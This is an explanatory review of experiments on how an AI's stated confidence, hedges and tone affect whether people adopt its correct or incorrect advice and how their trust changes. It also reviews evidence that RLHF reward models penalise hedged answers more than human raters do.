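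A ten-point drop in stated confidence therefore cut adoption by more than 16 points. Adoption may have fallen so much because the two scores were on either side of users' own accuracy. Someone who is right about 65% of the time has good reason to switch to an answer with a 70% score, and to keep their own answer when the score is 60%. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, an AI that says 85% when it should say 95% would do much less harm, because both figures are well above the user's own accuracy.

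The explanation also assumes that users' confidence in their own answers stays the same. In a later experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that it moves towards the AI's. An AI that sounds unsure may therefore make users doubt themselves too, which should make them more willing to switch. If this happened with the photographs, it wasn't enough to make up for the lower scores.

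Participants trusted the underconfident AI's predictions almost as much as the calibrated AI's, at 4.99 and 5.17 on a seven-point scale. Only 29% recognised that the AI was underconfident, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options (underconfident, calibrated or overconfident). Most participants seem to have assumed the confidence scores were accurate. Without feedback, they couldn't discover that an AI with 60% stated confidence was right 70% of the time.

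### When people know that the AI is underconfident

If people ignore an AI's correct answers because they believe a confidence score that is too low, telling them so should help. In their second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people a definition and an example of their AI's type (underconfident, calibrated or overconfident), along with feedback during practice. Participants then judged 30 photographs without feedback, as before.

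The share of participants who recognised that their AI was underconfident rose to 76%. But they trusted its confidence scores, predictions and overall capability less than participants with the calibrated AI trusted theirs, and they still adopted less of its advice.

| After an explanation and feedback | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
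| Advice adopted | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Disuse rate | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Misuse rate | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

The explanation changed what participants believed about the underconfident AI but did not make them use it more. None of the figures for this AI differed significantly from those in the first experiment, although participants could have added ten points to each of its scores and used it exactly like the calibrated AI.

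The overconfident AI had almost the same results, although the explanations gave participants reason to rely less on an AI that overstated its accuracy and more on one that understated it. Participants may have remembered only that the AI's confidence was wrong, and not in which direction. Li and colleagues also found that people who distrusted the scores tended to distrust the predictions (a correlation of 0.65). They call this concerning, because the AIs' predictions were equally accurate. They suggest this may be because people apply social expectations to computers and see a lack of confidence as a lack of skill or motivation.

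Li and colleagues define the disuse rate as the percentage of tasks on which a participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer. The figures in the table make sense only if this includes tasks on which the participant had already chosen the right city. People are right about 65% of the time alone, so even a participant who accepted every correction would have a disuse rate of about 65%. The disuse rates therefore don't mean that participants rejected 80% of the underconfident AI's correct advice.

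A better measure is how often participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one. If participants were wrong on about 35% of the photographs that the AI got right, the disuse rates imply the following:

- With the calibrated AI, they switched on 27.3% of the photographs it got right, which is about 78% of the times when they needed to.
- With the underconfident AI, they switched on 19.7%, or about 57% of the times when they needed to.

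Participants ignored about 43% of the correct answers they needed from the underconfident AI and 22% of those they needed from the calibrated one. The difference is about 1.6 photographs out of 30, almost the same as the difference in accuracy gains.

Misuse, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, didn't differ significantly between the three AIs. Participants with the underconfident AI missed more right answers without avoiding significantly more wrong ones, so they were worse at discriminating between the two. Low confidence also significantly increased disuse in the first experiment, where misuse of the underconfident AI was 29.6%, close to the calibrated AI's rate in the table.

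These results have limits. Only 42 participants used each AI in each experiment, and the AI's confidence appeared as a percentage beside a coloured bar, not as words in an answer. The example of underconfidence described an AI that states 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time, a larger gap than the actual AI had. Participants also received only ten rounds of feedback, whereas people get used to a real system over months.

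### When the label points the wrong way

Words can have as strong an effect as percentages. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, which expressed high, moderate or slight confidence, and could change their own. The AI got ten puzzles (50%) right, while people working alone in a pilot study had got 26% right.

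The confidence label was accurate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, and the other five had the middle label. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label was accurate and by 2 points where it was misleading. Participants followed the high and low labels even though, over the whole set, those labels were almost no help in telling which answers were right.

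Fregosi and colleagues found that when participants' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, most switched to the right answer if the AI was highly confident, but most didn't if it was slightly confident. They measured this with a ratio of odds, which is above 1 when people end up with a wrong answer more often than the right one. The ratio was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident, 1.44 when it was moderately confident and 5.96 when it was slightly confident.

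A similar ratio measures how often people who started with the right answer gave it up after wrong advice. It was 0.46 for high confidence and 0.14 for low confidence, so low confidence also helped people avoid mistakes. But confidence had a larger effect on the ratio for correct advice, which it changed by a factor of about eleven, compared with about three here. This may be partly because people who already have the right answer can often see why it is right, so they resist bad advice even when it sounds sure. People who are stuck have less basis for judging the advice, so the confidence label can determine whether they accept it.

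These factors are rough because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the puzzles with hesitant correct answers were also harder to understand, participants would have had another reason to reject those answers. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could have affected their results. Their participants also rated highly confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), whether or not the advice was right.

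### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

To be good, hedges have to appear mostly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with ones that an AI could actually produce. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place and where. The person can't see the AI's pieces, and the AI can't see the target pattern, so the person may ask for "the pink piece" when the AI has several.

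In the study, 210 people in the UK took the place of the person giving instructions. They read a recorded exchange and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

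| What the participant saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges wherever the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
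| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. A precise description helped them notice when the AI had picked the wrong piece. Perfectly placed hedges helped further, and participants then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

The 73.7% in the third row doesn't show how people react to hesitant correct answers, because the researchers hedged only wrong moves, about half of them. They could do this because they knew which moves were wrong. A real AI can't, because if it knew that a move was wrong, it could choose another piece.

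For the fourth version, Poelitz and colleagues based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty. They had asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant, and added a hedge when its answers were spread widely across the pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 13 (31%) were right, compared with 36% of all moves, so the hedge gave participants almost no information about whether a move was right.

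Participants still reacted strongly to the hedge. They accepted 49% of the hedged right moves, compared with 87% among participants who saw the same moves with only a description. For wrong moves, acceptance was 41% with the hedge and 57% without it. The hedge lowered acceptance more than twice as much for right moves as for wrong ones. The description had already led many participants to reject the wrong moves, so there was less acceptance for the hedge to reduce.

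Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points overall and of wrong moves by 6.9. Under the rule at the start of this section, if an AI is right 36% of the time, accepting fewer right moves loses 0.36 × 18.5 = 6.7 points and accepting fewer wrong moves gains 0.64 × 6.9 = 4.4. So the hedges did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI was usually wrong.

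The evidence that hedging does harm is weaker than the evidence that the placement of hedges matters. The self-hedging AI did significantly worse than the one with perfectly placed hedges, but neither of its drops in acceptance compared with the description alone was statistically significant. The figures for hedged right moves come from only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues present them as descriptive. Participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences. Some who didn't accept a right move may only have asked the AI to verify it, which would have taken a few seconds in a live game.

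Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. Poelitz and colleagues tested how well a model's uncertainty separated its wrong moves from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.55 and 0.66. Their uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague but hardly rose when several pieces looked alike, even though this caused many more errors. The models tended to pick one wrong piece and be almost as sure of it as they would have been of the right one.

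Even a well-placed hedge is useful only if people have a better alternative to the AI's answer. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly relied more on an AI's advice when its confidence was high than when it was low. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### When tone changes how people read

An AI can also sound unsure in the reasoning it gives for an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each, with step-by-step reasoning, about whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "clearly" and "definitely".

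| Tone of the explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to report an error but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. People have their own views about right and wrong, so they may not need the AI to sound sure before they agree with it. With the photographs and logic puzzles, by contrast, a participant who was stuck had little to go on except the AI's answer and how sure it sounded.

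The percentages in the table seem to include sound explanations, where reporting an error was a false alarm, so they may not show that the hedged tone helped people tell flawed explanations from sound ones. Participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations and 15.5% of sound ones. With equal numbers of all four kinds of explanation, that gives an average of about 48%, close to the 46% average across the three tones. The averages for agreement and trust are also consistent with this. A confident tone could therefore have made people less suspicious in general, not just worse at finding real errors. However, Park and colleagues found that the confident tone had the strongest effect on missing steps, the hardest flaw to notice, which suggests that it changed how carefully people read, at least in part. The difference between the hedged and neutral tones is small enough to be chance.

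In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how tone changes what people believe. They had 304 people in the United States judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. The responses had a hedged, neutral or very confident tone and contained either a little or a lot of supporting detail.

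The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. The experiment therefore shows how much correct information people leave unused, but not whether they can tell the AI's correct answers from wrong ones. Participants leaned toward the correct answer on 63.3% of the claims before reading the AI's responses and on 80.0% afterwards. That is less than half the improvement they would have made by always following the AI. These results combine all three tones, so hesitancy explains only part of the shortfall.

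For facts and opinions together, detailed responses in a neutral tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings, but were less effective at making people change sides. An AI may therefore gain little by making a plain statement emphatic. The neutral responses contained neither hedges nor words like "undoubtedly", so this result doesn't show that people prefer an AI that admits doubt.

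Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases. Wu and colleagues found that this often happened because people had misunderstood which side the AI was on, and that it was more likely when the AI expressed low confidence. Participants moved away from the position they thought the AI had taken in 12.2% of cases. Some people who appear to reject a hesitant correct answer may therefore have misread it, and clearer wording could help them understand it without making the AI sound more certain.

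## Does trust in an AI fall when it was right but unsure?

People who learn that an AI's hesitant answer was right usually trust the AI more afterwards. But if the AI's confidence scores had been reliable until then, a short run of such answers can lower people's earnings and make them less willing to bet on their own judgment of the AI. When an AI is always underconfident, people who get feedback can learn to allow for it within about 50 answers.

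### Five hesitant correct answers in a betting game

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a 60-round game in which participants bet on their own judgment of whether an AI was right and got feedback after every round. In rounds 11 to 15, 40 people saw five hesitant correct answers, and another 30 saw five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%. A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary answers.

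The confident errors did clear damage. People who saw them bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. Dhuliawala and colleagues note on a chart that when the first confident error appeared, the average bet was 8 cents and only 20% of participants judged the AI correctly. By round 35, their judgment had largely recovered, with 85% judging it correctly, but the average bet was still only 6 cents.

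Hesitant correct answers also lowered later bets, though by less than confident wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe users as "more forgiving" of hesitant correct answers, even though anyone who goes by the confidence score loses the bet in both cases.

The difference in earnings was much smaller. After round 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per round, people who had seen hesitant correct answers earned 4.2, and people who had seen confident errors earned 4.0. Over 45 rounds, that comes to roughly $2.34, $1.89 and $1.80.

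Earnings can fall because people bet less or because they misjudge the AI more often. Someone who bets *b* cents and is right with probability *a* earns *b*(2*a* − 1) per round on average. The control group bet 7 cents on average and was right 89% of the time, which gives 7 × 0.78, or about 5.5 cents, close to the actual figure. Dhuliawala and colleagues give no average bet for the people who saw hesitant correct answers. If it was 6 cents, earnings of 4.2 cents would mean that they judged the AI correctly 85% of the time. So they probably earned less partly because they judged the AI less accurately.

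The design of the ordinary rounds suggests why. The AI was right in 70% of them, with scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. (These scores weren't strictly calibrated, because an answer with a score of 30% was never right.) A participant who accepted only answers with scores above 45% would have been correct about 91% of the time, and the control group came close to that. The five hesitant correct answers were exceptions to this rule, but it worked again for the rest of the game. Participants who then ignored low scores would have lost money, because answers with scores below 45% were always wrong in those remaining rounds.

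The gap between 4.2 and 4.0 cents could easily be chance. In a follow-up, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors seen | Later earnings per round |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 2.9 cents |

People who saw three confident errors earned more than people who saw one, but each group had only about 27 to 39 people, so the difference is almost certainly noise. A single confident error didn't significantly lower bets, so a single hesitant correct answer probably wouldn't either, though Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't vary the number of hesitant correct answers.

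### Why the comparison isn't symmetrical

The two treatments also differed in how accurate they made the AI seem. By the end of round 15, people who had seen the hesitant correct answers had typically seen the AI get 12 of 15 answers right, while those who had seen the confident errors had typically seen it get 7 right. The second group's bets may therefore have fallen further because the AI seemed less accurate, and not only because people minded misplaced confidence more.

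For the same reason, the smaller drop after hesitant correct answers is easier to interpret. Those participants had just seen the AI do better than usual, so its accuracy gave them no reason to bet less. If they still bet less afterwards, the misleading scores must have been the cause.

The scores on the confident errors were also further from the outcomes. Their average penalty under Brier's rule was about 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the hesitant correct answers. Confident errors also gave people reason to doubt more of the later rounds, because about 26% of ordinary answers had scores of 70% or more, like the confident errors, while about 17% had scores below 40%, like the hesitant correct answers. These differences would make confident errors do more damage even if people minded both kinds of mismatch equally.

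Doubts about an AI's confidence can spread to other subjects. In another version of the game, the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia questions. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other one. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test hesitant correct answers this way, so it isn't known whether giving them in mathematics would reduce an AI's influence on trivia.

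It is also unclear how long any of these effects last. The average session took less than seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people who consult an AI only now and then may react less strongly. Within the session, history did matter. A statistical model that knew only the AI's current confidence score missed people's bets by 2.9 cents on average, while one that also knew what had happened earlier missed by 2.0 cents. (Part of that improvement must come from the fact that some people always bet more than others.)

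### One answer, followed by the truth

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 regular AI users in the United States one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. In the screenshot, a user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block would accelerate, or what dose of a blood pressure drug doctors recommend, and the chatbot gave either a right or a wrong answer.

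Four of the six versions of the screenshot showed how confident the chatbot was, using a high- or low-confidence label, a score of 85% or 30%, a speech bubble, or a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions". Of the other two versions, one showed only sources and one showed nothing extra. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

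Before they knew the outcome, participants who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The gap is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether the answer was right affected ratings by the same amount, which suggests that participants found it hard to judge the answers for themselves.

The effect is small, even though people say they value knowing when an AI is unsure. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions. But one of the least common ways they checked an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

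After the reveal, correctness mattered far more than anything else. Among participants who had seen some sign of confidence, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. All participants also rated how likely they were to use the chatbot, averaging 3.58 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one.

Trust probably rose less than it fell because people had expected the answer to be right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people estimated how likely an AI was to be right after each of 30 rounds with feedback. In 67% of rounds, they left their estimate exactly as it was. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected. Someone who gives an AI an 80% chance of being right is only 20 points off if it is right, but 80 points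 off if it is wrong. (An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that nothing changed in the person's mind, because people also round their answers and ignore small changes.)

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar pattern over time, in which feedback tended to raise people's trust in an AI overall but lowered it after a bad experience.

### Did the hesitant answer gain as much trust?

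Warren and colleagues also found that, averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. The size of this difference depended on whether the answer was right (*p* = 0.025).

From the published averages and test statistics, it is possible to work out roughly what happened in each case. The change in trust was more favourable for low confidence whether the answer was right or wrong, by about 0.05 points in one case and 0.2 in the other. The statistics don't show which case had the larger gap, but Warren and colleagues conclude that people judged confident errors especially harshly, so it was probably the wrong answers. The changes would then be roughly as follows:

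| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | +0.43 | −1.52 |
| Low confidence | +0.48 | −1.32 |

In these figures, people on average trusted the chatbot more once they learned that its hesitant answer was right, and their trust rose at least as much as it did after a confident correct answer. This conflicts with Warren and colleagues' description of the drop in trust after confident errors as more extreme than the drop after hesitant correct answers.

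A hesitant chatbot could still gain more trust from being right and end up slightly less trusted than a confident one, like the hesitant human advisers who kept being right. A change score depends on where trust started, and people who saw low confidence generally began with a less favourable view. If their trust started 0.15 points lower, the same as the gap in perceived accuracy, and then rose by 0.05 points more, it would still end 0.10 points lower.

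Warren and colleagues report that the effect of the confidence indicators disappeared once people knew whether the answer was correct. This means that the choice between, say, a label and a percentage made no clear difference to later trust, but how confident the chatbot had been may still have mattered. The test compared the six versions of the screenshot, and each version with an indicator included both people who saw high confidence and people who saw low confidence. If a high score raised later trust by 0.3 points and a low one lowered it by 0.3, the version with scores would average out to no effect.

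Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about how they would react to each kind of mismatch. The interviewees generally found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They considered a confident error much more serious, and one said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

One reason for this tolerance may be that people disagree about what confidence means. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If a user thinks "30%" means that the sources don't fully support an answer, a correct answer doesn't contradict the score.

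Participants in the experiment saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so the results measure trust but not reliance. They also couldn't tell from one hesitant correct answer that the AI was underconfident, so the experiment doesn't show how people react once they realise that an AI is underconfident.

### Fifty rounds with an underconfident AI

Testing whether trust falls requires people to see the same AI repeatedly. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of a game in which coloured dots moved on a screen for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, learned the outcome, and earned one cent for each correct judgment.

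Every version of the AI was right half the time, but the versions gave different confidence scores. The underconfident AI typically gave a score of about 50% when it was right and about 10% when it was wrong. Its average score was roughly 31%. The best way to use it was to accept any answer with a score above about 25%.

| Version of the AI | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
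| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Reversed (lower scores for right answers) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people used the underconfident AI as well as the standard one, although nobody had told them that its scores were too low or how often it was right. People had more trouble with reversed scores. In that group, 44% never really learned the pattern, meaning that they judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did that poorly. People can apparently correct for scores that are all too low, as long as a higher score still means that the AI is more likely to be right.

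### How people might learn this

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a mathematical model. In the model, a participant turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into a personal estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The logarithms turn probabilities into a scale on which 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. Baseline trust, *b*, sets the participant's estimate when the AI's confidence is 50%, because the last term is then zero. Sensitivity, *w*, sets how much the estimate changes when the AI's confidence changes. If *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the participant's estimate always equals the AI's confidence.

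After each round, the participant compares the estimate with the outcome. The error is *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The participant then makes two adjustments:

- *b* changes by a learning rate times the error;
- *w* changes by another learning rate times the error times log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

A larger surprise causes a larger adjustment. The learning rate can also differ between rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong.

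With the underconfident AI, average baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5 and sensitivity from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. When the AI's stated confidence was 50%, a participant with these average values would have put its chance of being right at 64% at first and 92% by the end. When it was 10%, the participant's estimate would have dropped from about 35% to 3%.

The score at which such a participant thought the AI equally likely to be right or wrong hardly changed, from about 26% at the start to 29% at the end, and it stayed close to the best cut-off. So participants were willing to trust answers with modest scores from the start, and mainly learned how much a difference between two scores meant. Their baseline trust rose along with their sensitivity to the scores. If only their sensitivity had risen, they would have ended up rejecting every answer with a score below about 45%.

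The model also separates trust in an AI's answers (baseline trust) from trust in its confidence scores (sensitivity). Suppose a new participant sees an answer with 30% confidence and gives it a 53% chance of being right. If it is right, baseline trust rises by 0.24, so the participant expects more right answers, and sensitivity barely changes. If it is wrong, baseline trust falls by only 0.07, but sensitivity rises by 0.22, so the participant takes low scores more seriously. Baseline trust changes more after the right answer because its learning rate was 0.51 after right answers and 0.14 after wrong ones.

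The model matched 75% of participants' individual judgments. But Li and Steyvers estimated its learning rates from those same judgments, so the model describes how people learned in this game and may not predict how they would learn elsewhere.

The game was also much easier to learn than most real situations. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants couldn't check the AI's answer and had only the score to go on. They got feedback immediately after every round. The scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, so an ideal player could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In the puzzle experiment, the GPT models' uncertainty was a far less reliable sign of whether their answers were right.

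Li and Steyvers also didn't ask participants what they thought of the AI. Someone could learn to use its scores well and still find it less credible than an AI that sounded sure.

### Why five answers did more harm than fifty

People may have learned in much the same way in the betting game and the dot game, although the results seem to conflict. In the betting game, five hesitant correct answers made people worse off for the next 45 rounds, while a steady supply of them in the dot game did no lasting harm. What people learned stayed true only in the dot game, where the hesitant correct answers kept coming.

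Suppose someone reaches round 11 of the betting game with baseline trust of 0.57 and sensitivity of 1.5 (both guesses), and learns at the rates estimated for the underconfident AI. In Li and Steyvers' model, five right answers at 25% confidence would raise this person's baseline trust to about 2.0. If the AI then gave an answer with 30% confidence, the person would put its chance of being right at 70%, up from 33% before the five answers.

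That would be a good estimate in the dot game, because the underconfident AI was right about three quarters of the time when its confidence score was 30%. But in the betting game, ordinary answers with a score of 30% were always wrong. Participants also had few chances to unlearn the lesson, because only about 13 of the last 45 answers were wrong.

This reading fits the earnings, but it doesn't fully explain why people bet less. They may have become less certain of what a confidence score meant after it misled them. The scores in the betting game changed meaning twice without warning, and a participant who noticed this had good reason to bet cautiously.

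The results from a single screenshot are also compatible with the model, in which one hesitant correct answer raises trust slightly and people need many more to learn how to read the scores. In the first ten rounds of the dot game, participants judged the underconfident AI correctly only 62% of the time. This may help explain why people in the city photograph experiment still did not use many of the underconfident AI's correct answers after ten practice rounds with feedback.

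### Learning depends on finding out

Outside experiments, people often don't learn whether an AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one of the answers. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

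When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they showed no sign of noticing which AI was reliable. Jones and colleagues varied the AIs' accuracy, not their confidence. But people who can't tell without feedback whether an AI is accurate are unlikely to notice that it is underconfident, because that also requires comparing how often it is right with how sure it sounds.

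Participants also tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Many users may therefore already trust an AI enough to accept some hesitant answers, as participants did at the start of the dot game.

Everyday users get some feedback, mostly by checking answers themselves. In Warren and colleagues' survey, about 95% of respondents said they checked at least some of a chatbot's answers, but only 14 of 1,000 said they always did. The people interviewed used confidence to decide which answers to check. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself".

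This makes the feedback lopsided. Someone who checks only the hedged answers will find many of the cases where the AI was right but unsure, and can learn that it is underconfident. They will rarely find a confident error, because a confident answer gives them less reason to check.

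## Do human ratings train AI systems to sound sure?

Human ratings probably push AI systems towards sounding sure. Raters seem to dislike hedges only slightly, but the models that learn from their ratings penalise hedges much more. Not all current AI systems overstate their confidence, and some understate it on some tasks.

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

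1. People known as raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second AI model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The developers train the AI system to give answers that score highly.

If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a rater chooses the first is

1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

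If raters choose the hedged version of an otherwise identical answer 47% of the time, an accurate reward model would score it only 0.12 points below the unhedged version. But training on that small difference can still lead the AI system to leave out the hedge every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the system from its starting point, which weakens the effect. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, warns that subtle biases in rating data easily pass to the final model.

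### How much do raters dislike hedges?

Raters often don't know which answer is right, so the confidence heuristic could lead them to choose the one that sounds surer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias in four sets of rating data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so hedged texts won about 47% of the time. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters seem to like plain statements best.

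This comparison didn't control for correctness, so hedged answers may have lost because they were wrong more often. When the same researchers asked nine AI systems to say how certain they were, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A similar difference in accuracy here could explain the entire three-point disadvantage.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone by giving AI systems hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of raters scored the texts for quality, another looked for errors, and a third scored assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't show that tone caused the higher quality scores, because better answers may also sound surer.

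The error ratings are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues themselves checked 300 texts for each type of error. By their count, the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without a style instruction, but raters reported more. Raters also missed more errors in assertive texts. These comparisons left out refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction. The researchers estimated correctness but couldn't hold it constant, since each instruction produced different texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.

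### Reward models penalise hedges more

Researchers can hold correctness constant by having a reward model score the same answer with different levels of stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 out of 10 to identical answers. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the original dataset marked the answer as better or worse.

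Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with words, comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on questions with known answers. They say a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer, which is also the order Brier's rule gives.

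All five reward models tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%. Some right answers therefore scored below wrong ones only because they sounded unsure. An AI system trained on such scores would learn to drop the hedge even when its doubt was justified.

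A reward model may be more biased against hedging than the raters it learns from. *Relying on the Unreliable* also tested a reward model trained on the same four sets of rating data. Plain openings to an answer scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. With a gap that large between plain and hedged openings, the formula above predicts that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but in the rating data hedged texts won about 47% of all their comparisons. The exact size of the gap may not mean much, though, because the test used unfinished answers, which a reward model is rarely given.

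Reward models can also differ from human raters in how they score vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. Reward models favoured the vague versions more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. Vague answers make many broad claims but needn't contain hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise such claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, training could teach an AI system to avoid penalties by being vague while still sounding sure.

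Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce the penalty for hedging. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers to find a direction that represents hedging, then removed that direction before the model produced its score. Afterwards, each model tended to score plain answers higher on questions where it had already ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it hadn't. The general penalty for hedging had apparently hidden some useful information about which answers were doubtful. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

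The method didn't work as well for stated levels of confidence. For one reward model, complete removal raised the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether it had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For the model that started with the highest correlation, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. Some preference for confidence is justified, and a correction can remove that too.

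### Do AI systems sound surer after training?

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The early versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, and the versions trained on human ratings (RLHF) did the reverse. A version of GPT-3 trained on example answers, but not with RLHF, still hedged more often, which suggests that the ratings caused the change. But the versions may also have differed in accuracy, and greater accuracy would justify surer wording.

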